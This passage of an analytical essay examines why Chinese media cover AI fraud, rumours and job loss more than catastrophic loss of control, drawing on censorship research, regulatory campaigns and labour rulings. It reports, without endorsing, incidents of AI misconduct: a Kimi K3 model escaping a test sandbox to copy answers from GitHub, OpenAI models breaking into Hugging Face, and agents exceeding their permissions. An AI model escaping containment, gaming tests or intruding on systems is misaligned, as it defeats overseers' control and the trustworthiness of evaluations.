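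China Daily's introduction to the interview mentions an open letter, probably the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. The editors write that some scientists, including AI pioneers, supported the letter, but they don't name any Chinese signatories. They add that the views in the interview aren't necessarily those of the newspaper. Such disclaimers are common on opinion pages, so this one doesn't show that the editors found the subject unusually sensitive.

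### Extinction warnings from abroad

Chinese outlets use blunter language when they report what foreigners have said. On 8 September 2026, the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic feared that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The Global Times covered the story, and Guangming Online, the website of another party newspaper, republished the Global Times version on 10 September. The headline warned that AI "could destroy humanity in the future" if it got out of control. David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates the opening, in which the Global Times also noted that the researchers did not call the threat imminent.

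The New York Times had published its own article about the researchers only the day before, so Chinese readers of the Guangming version learned of the warning almost as soon as American readers did, and in equally alarming terms. But they read it as foreign news, with an American company, American researchers and an American source. The Global Times separately attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic, so a newspaper that reports the danger may not accept the proposed remedy.

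Officials sometimes warn of a danger from foreign AI that doesn't depend on anyone losing control of it. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

### Who gives the warnings?

Chinese leaders mostly speak about loss of control in general terms and often to international audiences. Zhang Jun was addressing the United Nations, and Xi foreign guests at a meeting on global governance. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang similarly said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. But the framework is evidence that loss of control is not mainly a theme of Chinese diplomacy, because TC260 releases it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that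 version 2.0 was aimed primarily at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

Scientists explain the danger in more detail. Zeng is the most prominent in these reports, appearing in the *People's Daily*, China Daily and CCTV News. Andrew Yao 姚期智, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. MIRI took those remarks from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

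Yao and the computer scientist Zhang Yaqin 张亚勤 joined Bengio and other foreign researchers in London in April 2026 for a meeting on AI safety. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research described the meeting in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants warned that groups with limited technical skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, and they also warned about the misuse of biology. Both warnings concern harm that could be enormous but that people would cause deliberately.

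Scholars also discuss more speculative dangers. For the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Yang Qingfeng 杨庆峰 and colleagues (2026) wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. Such a report may not reach many ordinary newspaper readers.

Even when well-known scientists come to China, their warnings don't necessarily become the news. In July 2025, Hinton, Yao and Bengio attended a session on AI safety in Shanghai. The technology site IT Home's report on the session, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) ("China AI safety commitments framework released"), listed Hinton among the guests but focused on a set of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies, which included preventing risks from the most advanced AI. Other outlets may well have covered what Hinton said.

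Foreigners may be prominent in this coverage for a non-political reason: much of the news about loss of control comes from the United States, because American companies build most of the strongest models and employ many of the researchers who warn about them. One test would be how Chinese outlets covered an incident in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If they gave it much less attention than comparable American incidents, that would suggest they prefer the danger to be foreign, but if the coverage was similarly detailed, the location of the laboratories would be the better explanation.

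### The facts to be explained

The evidence supports parts of the usual picture of Chinese coverage and requires some changes to it. Any explanation has to fit these facts:

- **Fraud and rumours:** Chinese outlets can report AI crime in considerable detail, usually with information from the police.
- **Job loss:** Officials acknowledge the threat to jobs, but Chinese newspapers seem to emphasise it less than British and American ones do. It would be wrong to assume that Chinese outlets cover unemployment as freely as fraud. They may handle it more cautiously, which needs evidence of its own.
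- **Permission to discuss catastrophe:** Loss of control is an acceptable subject, even when it means the destruction of humanity. Xi has called for measures against it, and outlets belonging to the party have published warnings about it. A complete ban therefore can't explain why it gets less coverage.
- **Change over time:** Loss of control appears to have become more visible in 2026. Researchers have not yet measured the increase, and much of the new coverage concerns agents that exceed their permissions, with no immediate threat to humanity.
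- **Speakers and settings:** The gravest warnings usually come from scientists in interviews or from foreigners in foreign news, while leaders call for control in the language of policy. Domestic reporting about AI risk more often concerns criminals, users or compliance. An investigation of a Chinese laboratory that lost control of its own system would be a notable exception.
- **The international comparison:** An explanation that relies only on Chinese politics would not account for the similar dominance of everyday harms in English-language news.

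## Is it politically safer to blame criminals and platforms?

One political explanation for the pattern is that journalists who want to stay out of trouble write about fraud. Chinese censors tolerate some criticism if it isn't aimed at the central state. In a fraud story, a reporter can blame a criminal, or a company with weak controls, and show police and regulators protecting the public. A reporter who writes about AI escaping human control may end up asking whether the national AI strategy is reckless or whether the government could cope with a disaster.

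The evidence for this argument is uneven. Chinese journalists attack technology companies harshly while sparing the state. But they could also cover catastrophic risk without blaming Beijing, since the best-known incidents of 2026 happened in American laboratories. There is also little direct evidence that journalists weigh one kind of story against the other.

### What censors have reason to allow

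Watchdog journalism can help an authoritarian government stay in power, according to a mathematical model that the political scientist Peter Lorentzen presented in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014). Reporters who expose bad local officials help the central government govern better. But if they reveal discontent everywhere, unhappy people will learn how many others feel the same and may rise up together. Under some conditions, the government does best to allow investigations of lower-level officials and to adjust the number as social tensions change.

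Suppose officials in 10 of a country's 100 counties are stealing public money, and the censors allow up to 20 exposés a year. Reporters expose all 10. If officials in 60 counties are stealing, the censors block any reports after the twentieth. The government still learns about theft in 20 counties, but readers can't tell that the problem is three times as large as it looks. This works only while the criticism stays local, because if reporters convincingly attacked a national policy, people in every county would learn that they had the same complaint.

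Lorentzen's model doesn't directly cover fraudsters and technology companies, because they aren't officials. The central government learns little about corruption from a report on a face-swap ring, but such a report is also unlikely to start an uprising. An exposé of a platform is closer to what Lorentzen describes, since it can help regulators learn about a company they find hard to monitor. But Beijing sets the national AI strategy, so the government would want to stop attacks on that strategy.

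King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, reached a different view of national criticism. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, fast enough to save most posts before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. They then identified the event behind each sudden burst of discussion.

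Three of these events involved protest or people with a record of organising it: the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, demonstrations in Inner Mongolia and a bombing over housing demolition. Censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side on them, whether the writer criticised the state or supported it. On the one-child policy, official corruption and rising food prices, they removed only about 10%, again regardless of side. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, but removed one that condemned the bomber and praised the government's housing laws. King and colleagues conclude that the censors mainly want to stop people from acting together.

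Some of their smaller cases are close to the subject of AI risk. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted many of the posts about it, although the rumour had nothing to do with the state. They left up most posts about China putting its own nuclear programme on hold. They were apparently more worried about crowds in the shops than about doubts over a strategic technology.

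Blaming a company was not always safe either. After villagers gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about lead poisoning in children, censors deleted angry posts about such factories. If the censors still target posts linked to gatherings, they would delete a post urging laid-off workers to meet outside an AI company, but might leave up an essay accusing Beijing of reckless AI development.

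That condition may well not hold. The posts date from before Xi Jinping became leader, and the study could not measure what people decided not to write. An editor at a licensed newspaper also has more to lose than a blogger. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many of the sampled posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for critical comments on its proposals. After reanalysing the data, they recommend a more cautious version of the original claim.

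*Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) draws the line elsewhere, between complaints about the government's performance and challenges to the Party's right to lead. A warning that officials test AI models badly would be a complaint about performance, but a warning that one-party rule makes an AI disaster more likely would challenge the Party's right to lead.

Even local criticism carries risks. Provincial propaganda officials try to hide bad news that could hurt local careers. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, describes the deletion of a *Southern Weekly* report on misconduct among township officials. It may be safer for a provincial newspaper to report on a foreign AI laboratory than on the local police.

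### Who gets the blame in 23 investigations

The closest study of how Chinese journalists assign blame for AI is by Ji and colleagues, who analysed 23 investigations published on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. They searched WeChat articles for the Chinese words for "algorithm" and "AI" and got more than 45,000 results. From the first 30 pages, they picked 11 pieces that they judged to be journalistic investigations, then found 12 more in the accounts that had published those pieces. They excluded press releases, official statements, translations and ordinary news reports. About half of the investigations came from outlets that became known before the digital era, and the rest from newer ones.

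Nearly all the investigations were critical. Some journalists objected to mechanical logic in parts of life where people had not expected it. *Vista View* magazine described how users of dating apps learned to click on the "right" profiles to get better recommendations, instead of following their feelings. Others wrote about companies that reduce people to data, or about influencers who endangered their well-being to make videos they thought an algorithm would favour.

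Loss of human agency was another common complaint, especially at work. In 2020, Lai Youxuan of *People* magazine investigated why food delivery riders had so many accidents. She traced the problem to software that kept shortening delivery times, and described the riders as "trapped in the system". The article caused an outcry, and two large delivery platforms promised to adjust their apps.

The journalists relied mostly on interviews, fieldwork and outside experts. In the only clear attempt to test an algorithm, reporters from *Half Moon Talk* ordered taxis from the same place at the same time on different phones. In 5 of 12 tests, the app quoted iPhone users a higher price, though the difference was often less than half a yuan. The experiment was crude, but the reporters also quoted a Shanghai consumer protection official who called such pricing an abuse of power by the platforms.

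That official is typical of how government figures appear in the sample. Ji and colleagues describe the journalists as watchdogs towards private companies, exposing unfair prices, surveillance and control over workers. They also describe them as "loyal facilitators" for the state, who promoted its policies and protected its image. Some journalists presented new regulations as powerful solutions without examining how officials had written them or what harm they might do. They barely looked at the government's own uses of AI.

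This last omission is the study's best evidence for the political argument. Companies might attract criticism simply because everyone uses their apps, but the state's uses of AI also shape people's lives, perhaps more than any others, as Ji and colleagues suggest. American reporters have investigated such uses. Ji's Sixth Tone article about the same research mentions a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in software that predicted criminality. Readers' interests alone can't easily explain the lack of a Chinese counterpart. Practical obstacles may contribute, since Chinese newsrooms have little money for technical reporting and engineers often refuse interviews, as Kuai explains in Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI*. But reporters still wrote about companies that turned them away.

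The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers chose the articles deliberately rather than at random, and investigations are likely to be critical in any country. They would also have missed any article that attacked a ministry and had since disappeared from WeChat. The researchers say the sample excludes state media, but it includes *Half Moon Talk*, a Xinhua magazine. Fourteen of the 23 articles date from before 2023, so most of the sample predates the boom in generative AI.

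None of the headlines mentions fraud, rumours or human extinction. The sample is good evidence that journalists can blame platforms, but it offers almost no evidence about criminals, and it can't show that anyone chose a fraud story over a story about catastrophe. Some of the language comes close to describing loss of control, with journalists writing of algorithms "taking control" of workflows and "ruling" over parts of life. Readers could evidently encounter the idea of machines dominating people, as long as private companies owned the machines.

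Three headlines from 2023 are about AI taking people's jobs, including one that translates as "AI is really about to make me unemployed". Political safety explains this coverage less well than it explains coverage of fraud. Job loss involves no crime, and employers who replace workers with AI are adopting a technology that the state promotes. In a 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, told the media to publicise progress in AI so that the whole of society would support its development. If political safety matters, we would expect Chinese outlets to cover AI fraud most freely, abuses by platforms somewhat less freely, and mass unemployment least freely.

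### From Baotou to Hugging Face

The Baotou case of 2023 shows how well a fraud story suits a cautious editor. The victim, a Mr Guo who represented a technology company in Fuzhou, received a WeChat video call from an unnamed fraudster with a friend's face and voice. Police in two cities, with a bank's help, stopped 3.37 million of the 4.3 million yuan he sent and were still looking for the other 931,600, according to China Daily. The police also advised people to guard their facial images and fingerprints, and to phone a friend before sending money.

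A more hostile reporter could have asked why China's rules on deepfakes hadn't helped Guo. Sixth Tone's *Scammers Dupe Man of Millions Using AI-Cloned Voice and Face* notes that the country's internet regulator had introduced them that January, three months before the call. But the question does the regulator little damage, because few people expect a new rule to stop every criminal. The story also ends reassuringly, with more than three quarters of the money saved.

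A news story about loss of control can have the same roles. One example is CCTV News 央视新闻's *OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫* (2026), a July report from the state broadcaster on OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its models. The victim was Hugging Face, and the culprits were the models and the American company behind them. A Chinese company's AI model helped with the rescue. Liu Xingliang 刘兴亮, a scholar of the digital economy, advised companies to give safety the same weight as capability, test models more rigorously before release and cooperate across borders.

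Liu was fairly gentle with OpenAI. He compared the models to a clever and determined employee, and he called the company's joint investigation with Hugging Face a positive sign. Still, nothing in the report could embarrass a Chinese official, so its treatment of blame was at least as politically safe as the Baotou story's.

It is harder for journalists to present the state as the rescuer from catastrophic AI risk than from fraud or hacking. Police can recover stolen money, and engineers can shut intruders out of a computer system, but nobody can rescue people after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. A journalist who takes that danger seriously has to write about prevention, and so about whether the people in charge are doing enough. Journalists can still present China as the one government that is preparing properly, as CCTV News did when it cited China's safety framework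 in its September report on the United Nations debates.

### The American culprit and the Chinese one

Official outlets have taken the opportunity to blame American companies. In August 2026, the state magazine *Beijing Review* published Yang 杨 (2026), *Who's watching the machines?*, which treats the Hugging Face break-in as proof of a serious gap in AI governance. The article contrasts this new danger with the familiar worries of earlier years, such as misinformation and biased algorithms.

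Columnist Li Yang goes further in China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), arguing that investors reward AI companies for speed and size, while safety work costs money and delays releases. Li says that because so much American growth now depends on a few companies, the US government is under pressure to protect them from regulation for fear of slower growth or lost technological leadership. Li wants independent tests, legal liability and reliable emergency shutdowns, and thinks it may already be too late for effective oversight in some areas.

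Much of this reasoning would apply to China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. Chinese companies are also investing heavily in agents, and the founder of DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI companies, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". A Chinese columnist could therefore write a version of Li's article about China, arguing that Beijing's desire for growth and leadership makes AI dangerous. If the political argument is right, editors would be much more reluctant to print that article than Li's.

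The Kimi K3 incident of August 2026 tested a milder version. Frontier Security, the American company that reported it, said Moonshot's model got online during a test and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but did not attack anyone. The test ran on software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which blamed Frontier Security for setting it up badly.

Chinese commercial media openly reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test sandbox to look for answers. Heng Yu 衡宇 (2026) wrote in the headline of *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* that Kimi had "lost control too". The article treated this jokingly, as if a star pupil had sneaked out of an exam, but it also reported the criticism that Kimi lacked the safeguards of other leading models. Three days later, National Business Daily 每日经济新闻 asked in the headline of *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) whether this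 was loss of control or a flaw in the test. The newspaper asked Moonshot for an interview, but the company declined to comment. The article also stressed that Chinese models are much less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American ones.

So a Chinese company can be the culprit in a story about loss of control, at least when the damage is slight and the outlet is commercial. This agrees with what Ji and colleagues found about platforms. Two articles can't show how official outlets treated the incident, or how any outlet would treat a serious accident. Political safety should matter most when reporters have to decide whether to question a regulator's approval, as they would if a Chinese model approved for public use broke into a hospital's computers.

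### Plenty of fraud, little catastrophe

Political safety probably affects how Chinese journalists write about AI fraud more than how often they write about it. Many politically safe subjects get little coverage, so safety alone doesn't explain why fraud gets so much. Everyday AI harms also get more coverage than catastrophic risk in English-language news from countries where no propaganda department instructs editors, which suggests that fraud would be a common subject in China even without censorship.

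Even the flattering portrayal of the police may be less political than it seems, because crime reporters in most countries depend on the police for information. Researchers could compare how often British and Chinese reports on similar AI fraud cases criticise the police, regulators or banks. If the British reports did so much more often, that would support the political explanation better than any count of fraud stories could.

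Political safety can explain why Chinese media would rarely investigate Beijing's own AI strategy, but not why they give catastrophic risk little space overall. Editors can safely cover the risks from American laboratories, and could have done so as early as 2023, when leading scientists in the West warned of human extinction from AI.

Defenders of the political explanation could reply that editors didn't yet know catastrophic risk was safe to cover. When the limits are vague, a cautious editor waits until leaders and official newspapers have spoken. On this view, coverage of loss of control should rise after official signals, whereas if editors follow events, it should rise after incidents. Coverage from the summer of 2026 can't show which is right, because Xi called for measures against loss of control on 17 July and OpenAI admitted the break-in on 21 July. The first two versions of the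 safety framework and the *People's Daily* conversation with Zeng Yi would make a better test, because they all came out before the break-in. If commercial outlets wrote more about catastrophic risk in the weeks after each of them, they had probably been waiting for permission.

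## How does the state's concern for social stability shape coverage?

Chinese officials actively promote coverage of fraud. On 10 June 2026, the party's Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, launched a month of anti-fraud publicity. According to a Xinhua notice, the main news media and online platforms were to publish series of anti-fraud reports throughout the month. The Propaganda Department also tells editors what to leave out.

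Chinese officials use the term stability maintenance (*weiwen*, 维稳) for the state's effort to prevent unrest, panic and organised protest. This effort can encourage coverage of some AI harms and discourage coverage of others. A police warning about face-swapping scams may stop people from losing their savings, and people who lose their savings sometimes protest. An article predicting that AI will leave millions of graduates without work could frighten or anger readers, so officials may prefer that it not be published.

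Concern for social stability could explain almost any coverage, since officials might publicise a danger to protect the public or hush it up to prevent panic. To test the explanation, we need a version that predicts which dangers they will publicise and which they will hush up. One such version is that officials favour stories about harms the state can visibly remedy and discourage stories about harms it can't.

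### Police publicity about fraud

The June campaign's slogan told people not to listen, believe or be greedy. Neighbourhood committees and volunteers were to take the message to homes, villages, schools and businesses. The police planned a press conference, a television special with the state broadcaster and a new handbook on avoiding fraud.

At the press conference on 12 June, an official said that reported telecom fraud had fallen year on year for eight months in a row, according to Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026). According to the notice about the launch, police solved 258,000 cases in 2025 and made more than 6.7 million visits to talk people out of falling for fraud. Authorities also blocked payments worth 217 billion yuan. With so much money at stake, even a government with no fear of unrest would have good reason to warn people.

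The notice doesn't mention AI, but it is good evidence that propaganda officials ask for fraud stories in general, which probably increases coverage of AI fraud too. Xinhua published its investigation of the Jiaozhou face-swap ring on 22 June, in the middle of the publicity month. The timing may be a coincidence, but the article suited the campaign well. Local police told the Xinhua reporters that they were trying to move from solving cases to preventing them, and a news story about how a fraud works is an easy way to help do that.

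The police don't want too much alarm, even about fraud. In late May 2023, after the Baotou case became known, police in several cities urged people to be more careful, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese authorities warn public against AI fraud* (2023). About two weeks later, Xinhua asked the Ministry of Public Security about claims that AI fraud had broken out nationwide. The ministry called the claims untrue and said that such cases made up a very small share of fraud. It also promised more publicity and better technical defences. The police apparently wanted people to be wary of unexpected video calls without distrusting all video calls.

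The ministry's answer suggests that AI fraud was getting more attention in 2023 than its share of cases would explain. It is unclear whether this is still true. On 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli 姜国利, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, gave reporters several figures about AI crime but no count of AI fraud cases. According to Science and Technology Daily, he did describe a police warning system that looks for signs of AI fraud, such as repeated video calls from strangers and silent calls that record the victim's voice. The police have also added a tool to their anti-fraud app to check suspicious videos, recordings and pictures for traces of AI. Jiang finished by promising to protect people's rights and "overall social stability" (社会大局稳定), and an official is unlikely to link AI crime to stability more directly than this.

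### Campaigns against AI misuse and rumours

The CAC runs its own campaigns under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). One in 2025 dealt with AI abuse, especially deepfakes, cloned voices and unlabelled AI content. A second began on 30 April 2026 and was due to last four months. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of literary classics and low-grade AI output known as "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

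All the figures in the table are minimums. They come from Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025), Wang Xuemei's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Results announced | AI products, websites or apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
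| 6 July 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

In February 2026, between the two campaigns, regulators announced penalties for another 13,421 accounts over unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

These numbers don't measure how fast AI misuse is growing, because the regulator kept changing what it looked for. The first phase in 2026 targeted unregistered models, poor safety checks and data poisoning (planting bad material in a model's training data). The second focused on disinformation, impersonation and content harmful to minors. Each announcement gave editors a story with both a harm and an official response to it.

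AI rumours seem to be a small part of Chinese police work on rumours. *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, police investigated over 170 cases of people using AI tools to create rumours and dealt with more than 190 people. *China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (Du, 2026) reports that by mid-September, police had solved more than 11,000 cases involving rumours of all kinds about accidents, disasters, the economy and people's livelihoods. If the police worked at a steady pace and counted in the same way both times, AI rumours made up about 2% of the total. China was policing rumours long before chatbots existed, and that campaign now also covers rumours made with AI.

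Some of these rumours are about the dangers of AI. In August 2026, police publicised 14 cases of false claims that had hurt businesses. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who said that a self-driving vehicle had hit a sanitation worker and that a company had used AI to fake its video of a drifting car. Police said he had made up both claims, and that rumours like these damaged the companies' reputations and worried their customers.

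When police correct a false warning, they do not suppress a true one. But a passer-by who sees a real accident involving a driverless car may be unable to prove what happened, and might decide not to post anything after reading about the man in Yangzhou. Researchers who count stories about "AI rumours" should therefore separate those that warn readers about AI spreading falsehoods from those that tell readers a warning about AI was false.

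### The campaign against negative emotion

The clearest example of the state discouraging gloom is a two-month Qinglang campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions", which the CAC announced on 22 September 2025. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* details the notice, which names four kinds of content: posts that set social groups against each other, spread fear and anxiety, encourage violence and hostility, or dwell too much on pessimism.

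None of the examples of "fear and anxiety" is a prediction of an AI catastrophe, although the phrase seems broad enough to cover one. The examples include invented disasters, forged government announcements, economic rumours presented as inside information, sensational conspiracy theories, and sham experts who make people anxious about jobs, relationships or education in order to sell them courses. Under pessimism, the CAC listed claims that hard work or education is useless, and isolated bad cases that people exaggerate to promote a world-weary outlook. AI comes up only as a tool for making violent content more shocking. Newsgd's account doesn't mention pessimism about technology.

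Some talk about AI would fall under these rules anyway. An influencer who invents credentials, says that AI will abolish office jobs next year and offers a course on how to survive matches the sham expert example almost exactly. A post advising students to stop studying because superintelligence will soon outdo them comes close to "education is useless". But a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI gets out of control doesn't resemble any of the examples.

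Platforms may not draw such careful distinctions. Shijie Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, argues that the vague criteria led them to hide or delete posts indiscriminately out of caution. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group, thinks such campaigns work through vagueness, because editors who don't know the limits will be more cautious. The 2025 campaign followed a similar one in December 2023, which targeted short videos that spread panic and, for the first time, named pessimism, according to South China Morning Post's *China's online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and 'pessimism'*.

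Within a week of the 2025 announcement, four influencers with huge followings had lost their accounts. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) says they were known for remarks about class and consumer habits, education advice, luxury travel, and picking fights with other influencers. Platforms also removed people who showed themselves "lying flat", or living cheaply and refusing to compete for a career. None of the people Global Voices or Wang names was known for talking about AI, and neither source mentions a deleted warning about AI catastrophe.

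That is weak evidence that censors leave such warnings alone. Both sources focus on the most famous victims of a broad campaign, so they could easily have missed an essay on extinction by a little-known blogger. A researcher could find better evidence by searching collections of leaked directives and deleted WeChat articles for *shikong* and the Chinese word for extinction.

The case closest to AI risk is Zhang Xuefeng 张雪峰, an education adviser with 65 million followers across the main platforms. Platforms banned Zhang on the first day of the campaign, and nobody gave a reason. Wang thinks it was probably because Zhang often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find jobs. Global Voices mentions other complaints, including that Zhang dismissed mathematics, physics and chemistry as employment traps and sold a 17,999-yuan package to parents hoping to get their children into a good university.

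Zhang's accounts came back on 22 October, again without explanation. In the next livestream, Zhang told viewers that every university subject had great potential and could lead to satisfying work. Official youth unemployment had reached 18.9% that August. If Wang is right about the cause, the authorities can find a discussion of graduate unemployment too gloomy even when it has nothing to do with AI.

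### Job loss and the change of tone on automation

Concern for stability does not easily explain coverage of job loss, because it gives officials reasons both to publicise the issue and to limit coverage. Workers need to know their rights and learn new skills, which calls for publicity. But workers who share a grievance may also organise, which the state rarely tolerates. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, the government cracked down and jailed people.

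*How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, traces how official language about automation changed. Drivers who feared losing work to driverless taxis had held scattered protests or near-protests. At the time, a Xinhua commentary could still compare people who saw autonomous driving as a monstrous threat with a sock knitter smashing a knitting machine. The comparison recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

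The drivers' frustration continued, and ChinaTalk found that state-affiliated outlets softened their tone, increasingly treating anxiety about automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve. ChinaTalk understands the official line to be that companies should now adopt AI but also retrain their staff and keep them on for as long as possible.

Two legal cases supported the new line. In December 2025, a labour arbitration panel in Beijing ruled that an employer may not dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job more cheaply. A Hangzhou court reached the same conclusion in April 2026. In that case, a financial technology company said AI could take over the work of a quality checker who earned 25,000 yuan a month, and offered him a different post at 15,000 yuan. It fired him when he refused. He won in arbitration and twice in court, and the company had to pay him more than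 260,000 yuan in compensation.

Both became "representative cases" (典型案例), which courts and arbitration panels pick out to teach the public and other officials how to handle a type of dispute. One court's ruling doesn't bind the others in China as a precedent would in the United States, so this selection matters a great deal. ChinaTalk's interviews suggest that the process works roughly as follows:

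1. A worker complains to an arbitration panel or sues.
2. Officials consider whether the dispute reflects a wider problem. Party committees supervise the courts at each level, and judges try to anticipate what their superiors want.
3. If the officials want to send a signal, the court promotes the ruling as a representative case and works with state media to publicise it.
4. Regulators issue guidance, other courts follow the same line, and state media explain it.

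Readers then learn that a complaint like theirs can succeed, which may bring more complaints and start the process again. Officials can also make cases less visible. Over three months in early 2021, the Supreme People's Court removed more than 11 million cases from its public database, including some on subjects the leadership considered sensitive.

The steps don't always come in this order. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2024 that using a recognisable voice without consent can violate a person's rights. But in March 2026, after several well-known voice actors publicly protested that companies were copying their voices with AI, state media described voice cloning as a legal grey area. The ruling alone doesn't seem to have settled the matter, and the public complaints seem to have given the media a reason to return to it.

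ChinaTalk spoke to specialists in Chinese law and labour, and its account is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the drivers' protests changed Xinhua's tone. Xinhua publishes many commentaries, and one mocking article may never have reflected settled policy. Officials could also have changed their minds because of the generally weak job market.

The Hangzhou case shows how an editor can safely tell a story about AI and unemployment. It has the same roles as a fraud story, with an employer that broke the law and a court that made it pay. But the ruling does not help graduates whom no company hires, because no employer has wronged them in a way a court could punish. If AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, there will be many more people in this position than workers with a strong case for unfair dismissal.

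The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, also has to represent workers while supporting the state's policy of adopting AI. It has about 300 million members on paper, but the sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that the state expects it to represent them without confronting management or leading strikes. Its newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, tried to balance the two aims in a four-part series on protecting workers' rights in the age of AI, according to ChinaTalk.

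If stability maintenance shapes coverage, Chinese outlets should readily report dismissals that a court has remedied and retraining schemes that officials have set up, but be much more reluctant to predict mass unemployment. That would fit the finding that Chinese newspapers stress job losses less than British and American ones do. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction directly. A researcher could compare the share of articles about AI and jobs that include an official remedy across several countries. If the share were no higher in China, that would count against the explanation.

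### Why loss of control fits this pattern badly

Two examples suggest that the state's ability to remedy a harm matters more than public complaints in deciding what officials publicise. Very few ordinary people would notice data poisoning, let alone complain about it, but the CAC could act against it and announced that it had. Many young people are unhappy about their job prospects, which the state cannot quickly improve, and a ban kept the best-known adviser on the subject off the internet for a month. Two examples are limited evidence, and the second rests on Wang's guess about the reason for the ban.

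The CAC's figures also suggest that officials and platforms were finding most of the offending material themselves. In the first two months of the 2025 campaign, platforms in Zhejiang province blocked or removed 25.5 million items and user queries. Beijing's new channel for reporting AI abuse handled 26 reports, according to Jiang.

Stability maintenance might keep loss of control over AI out of the news because officials find the subject too alarming, because they have no remedy to show, or because nobody has complained about it.

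Fear of alarming the public is the least convincing of these explanations. A party newspaper's website ran a headline saying that AI could destroy humanity, and the CAC's notice on negative emotion does not forbid such reports. When the public grew worried about AI fraud in 2023, the police reassured people and kept issuing warnings. Alarm might matter more if the runaway system were Chinese and people thought it could affect them.

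The lack of complaints was an obstacle until recently. *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), a study of AI crime in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI, crimes against AI systems, and crimes that an AI system commits on its own. Police had seen growing numbers of people use AI for crime since 2015, but no AI system had yet committed a crime on its own. There was no victim to go to the police or sue, so no court could turn such a crime into a representative case. This explains the shortage of domestic news stories better than the shortage of commentary, since a columnist can write about a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 did have a victim, but it was an American company with no reason to complain to a Chinese court.

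The lack of a remedy for catastrophic risk explains more of the gap in coverage. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 of the safety framework are only a recommendation, and Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for testing the most advanced AI was behind America's. The police can announce how many rumour-mongers they have caught, but officials have no such figures yet for AI systems stopped by circuit breakers. Even the safety reviews that the police were planning in July 2026 were meant to keep criminals from misusing AI services. CCTV News described measures in some detail when it had some to report, in its September coverage of the United Nations debates.

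Two future events could help separate the last two explanations. If regulators began compulsory tests for loss of control and published the results in a month with no new incident, a rise in official coverage would suggest that reporters had lacked a remedy to describe. If a Chinese AI agent emptied its users' bank accounts before regulators had a response, prompt and critical coverage would suggest that reporters had lacked victims to write about. Silence until the first arrest or court ruling would again suggest that they had lacked a remedy.

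## Do faith in development and rivalry with the United States leave less room for talk of catastrophe?

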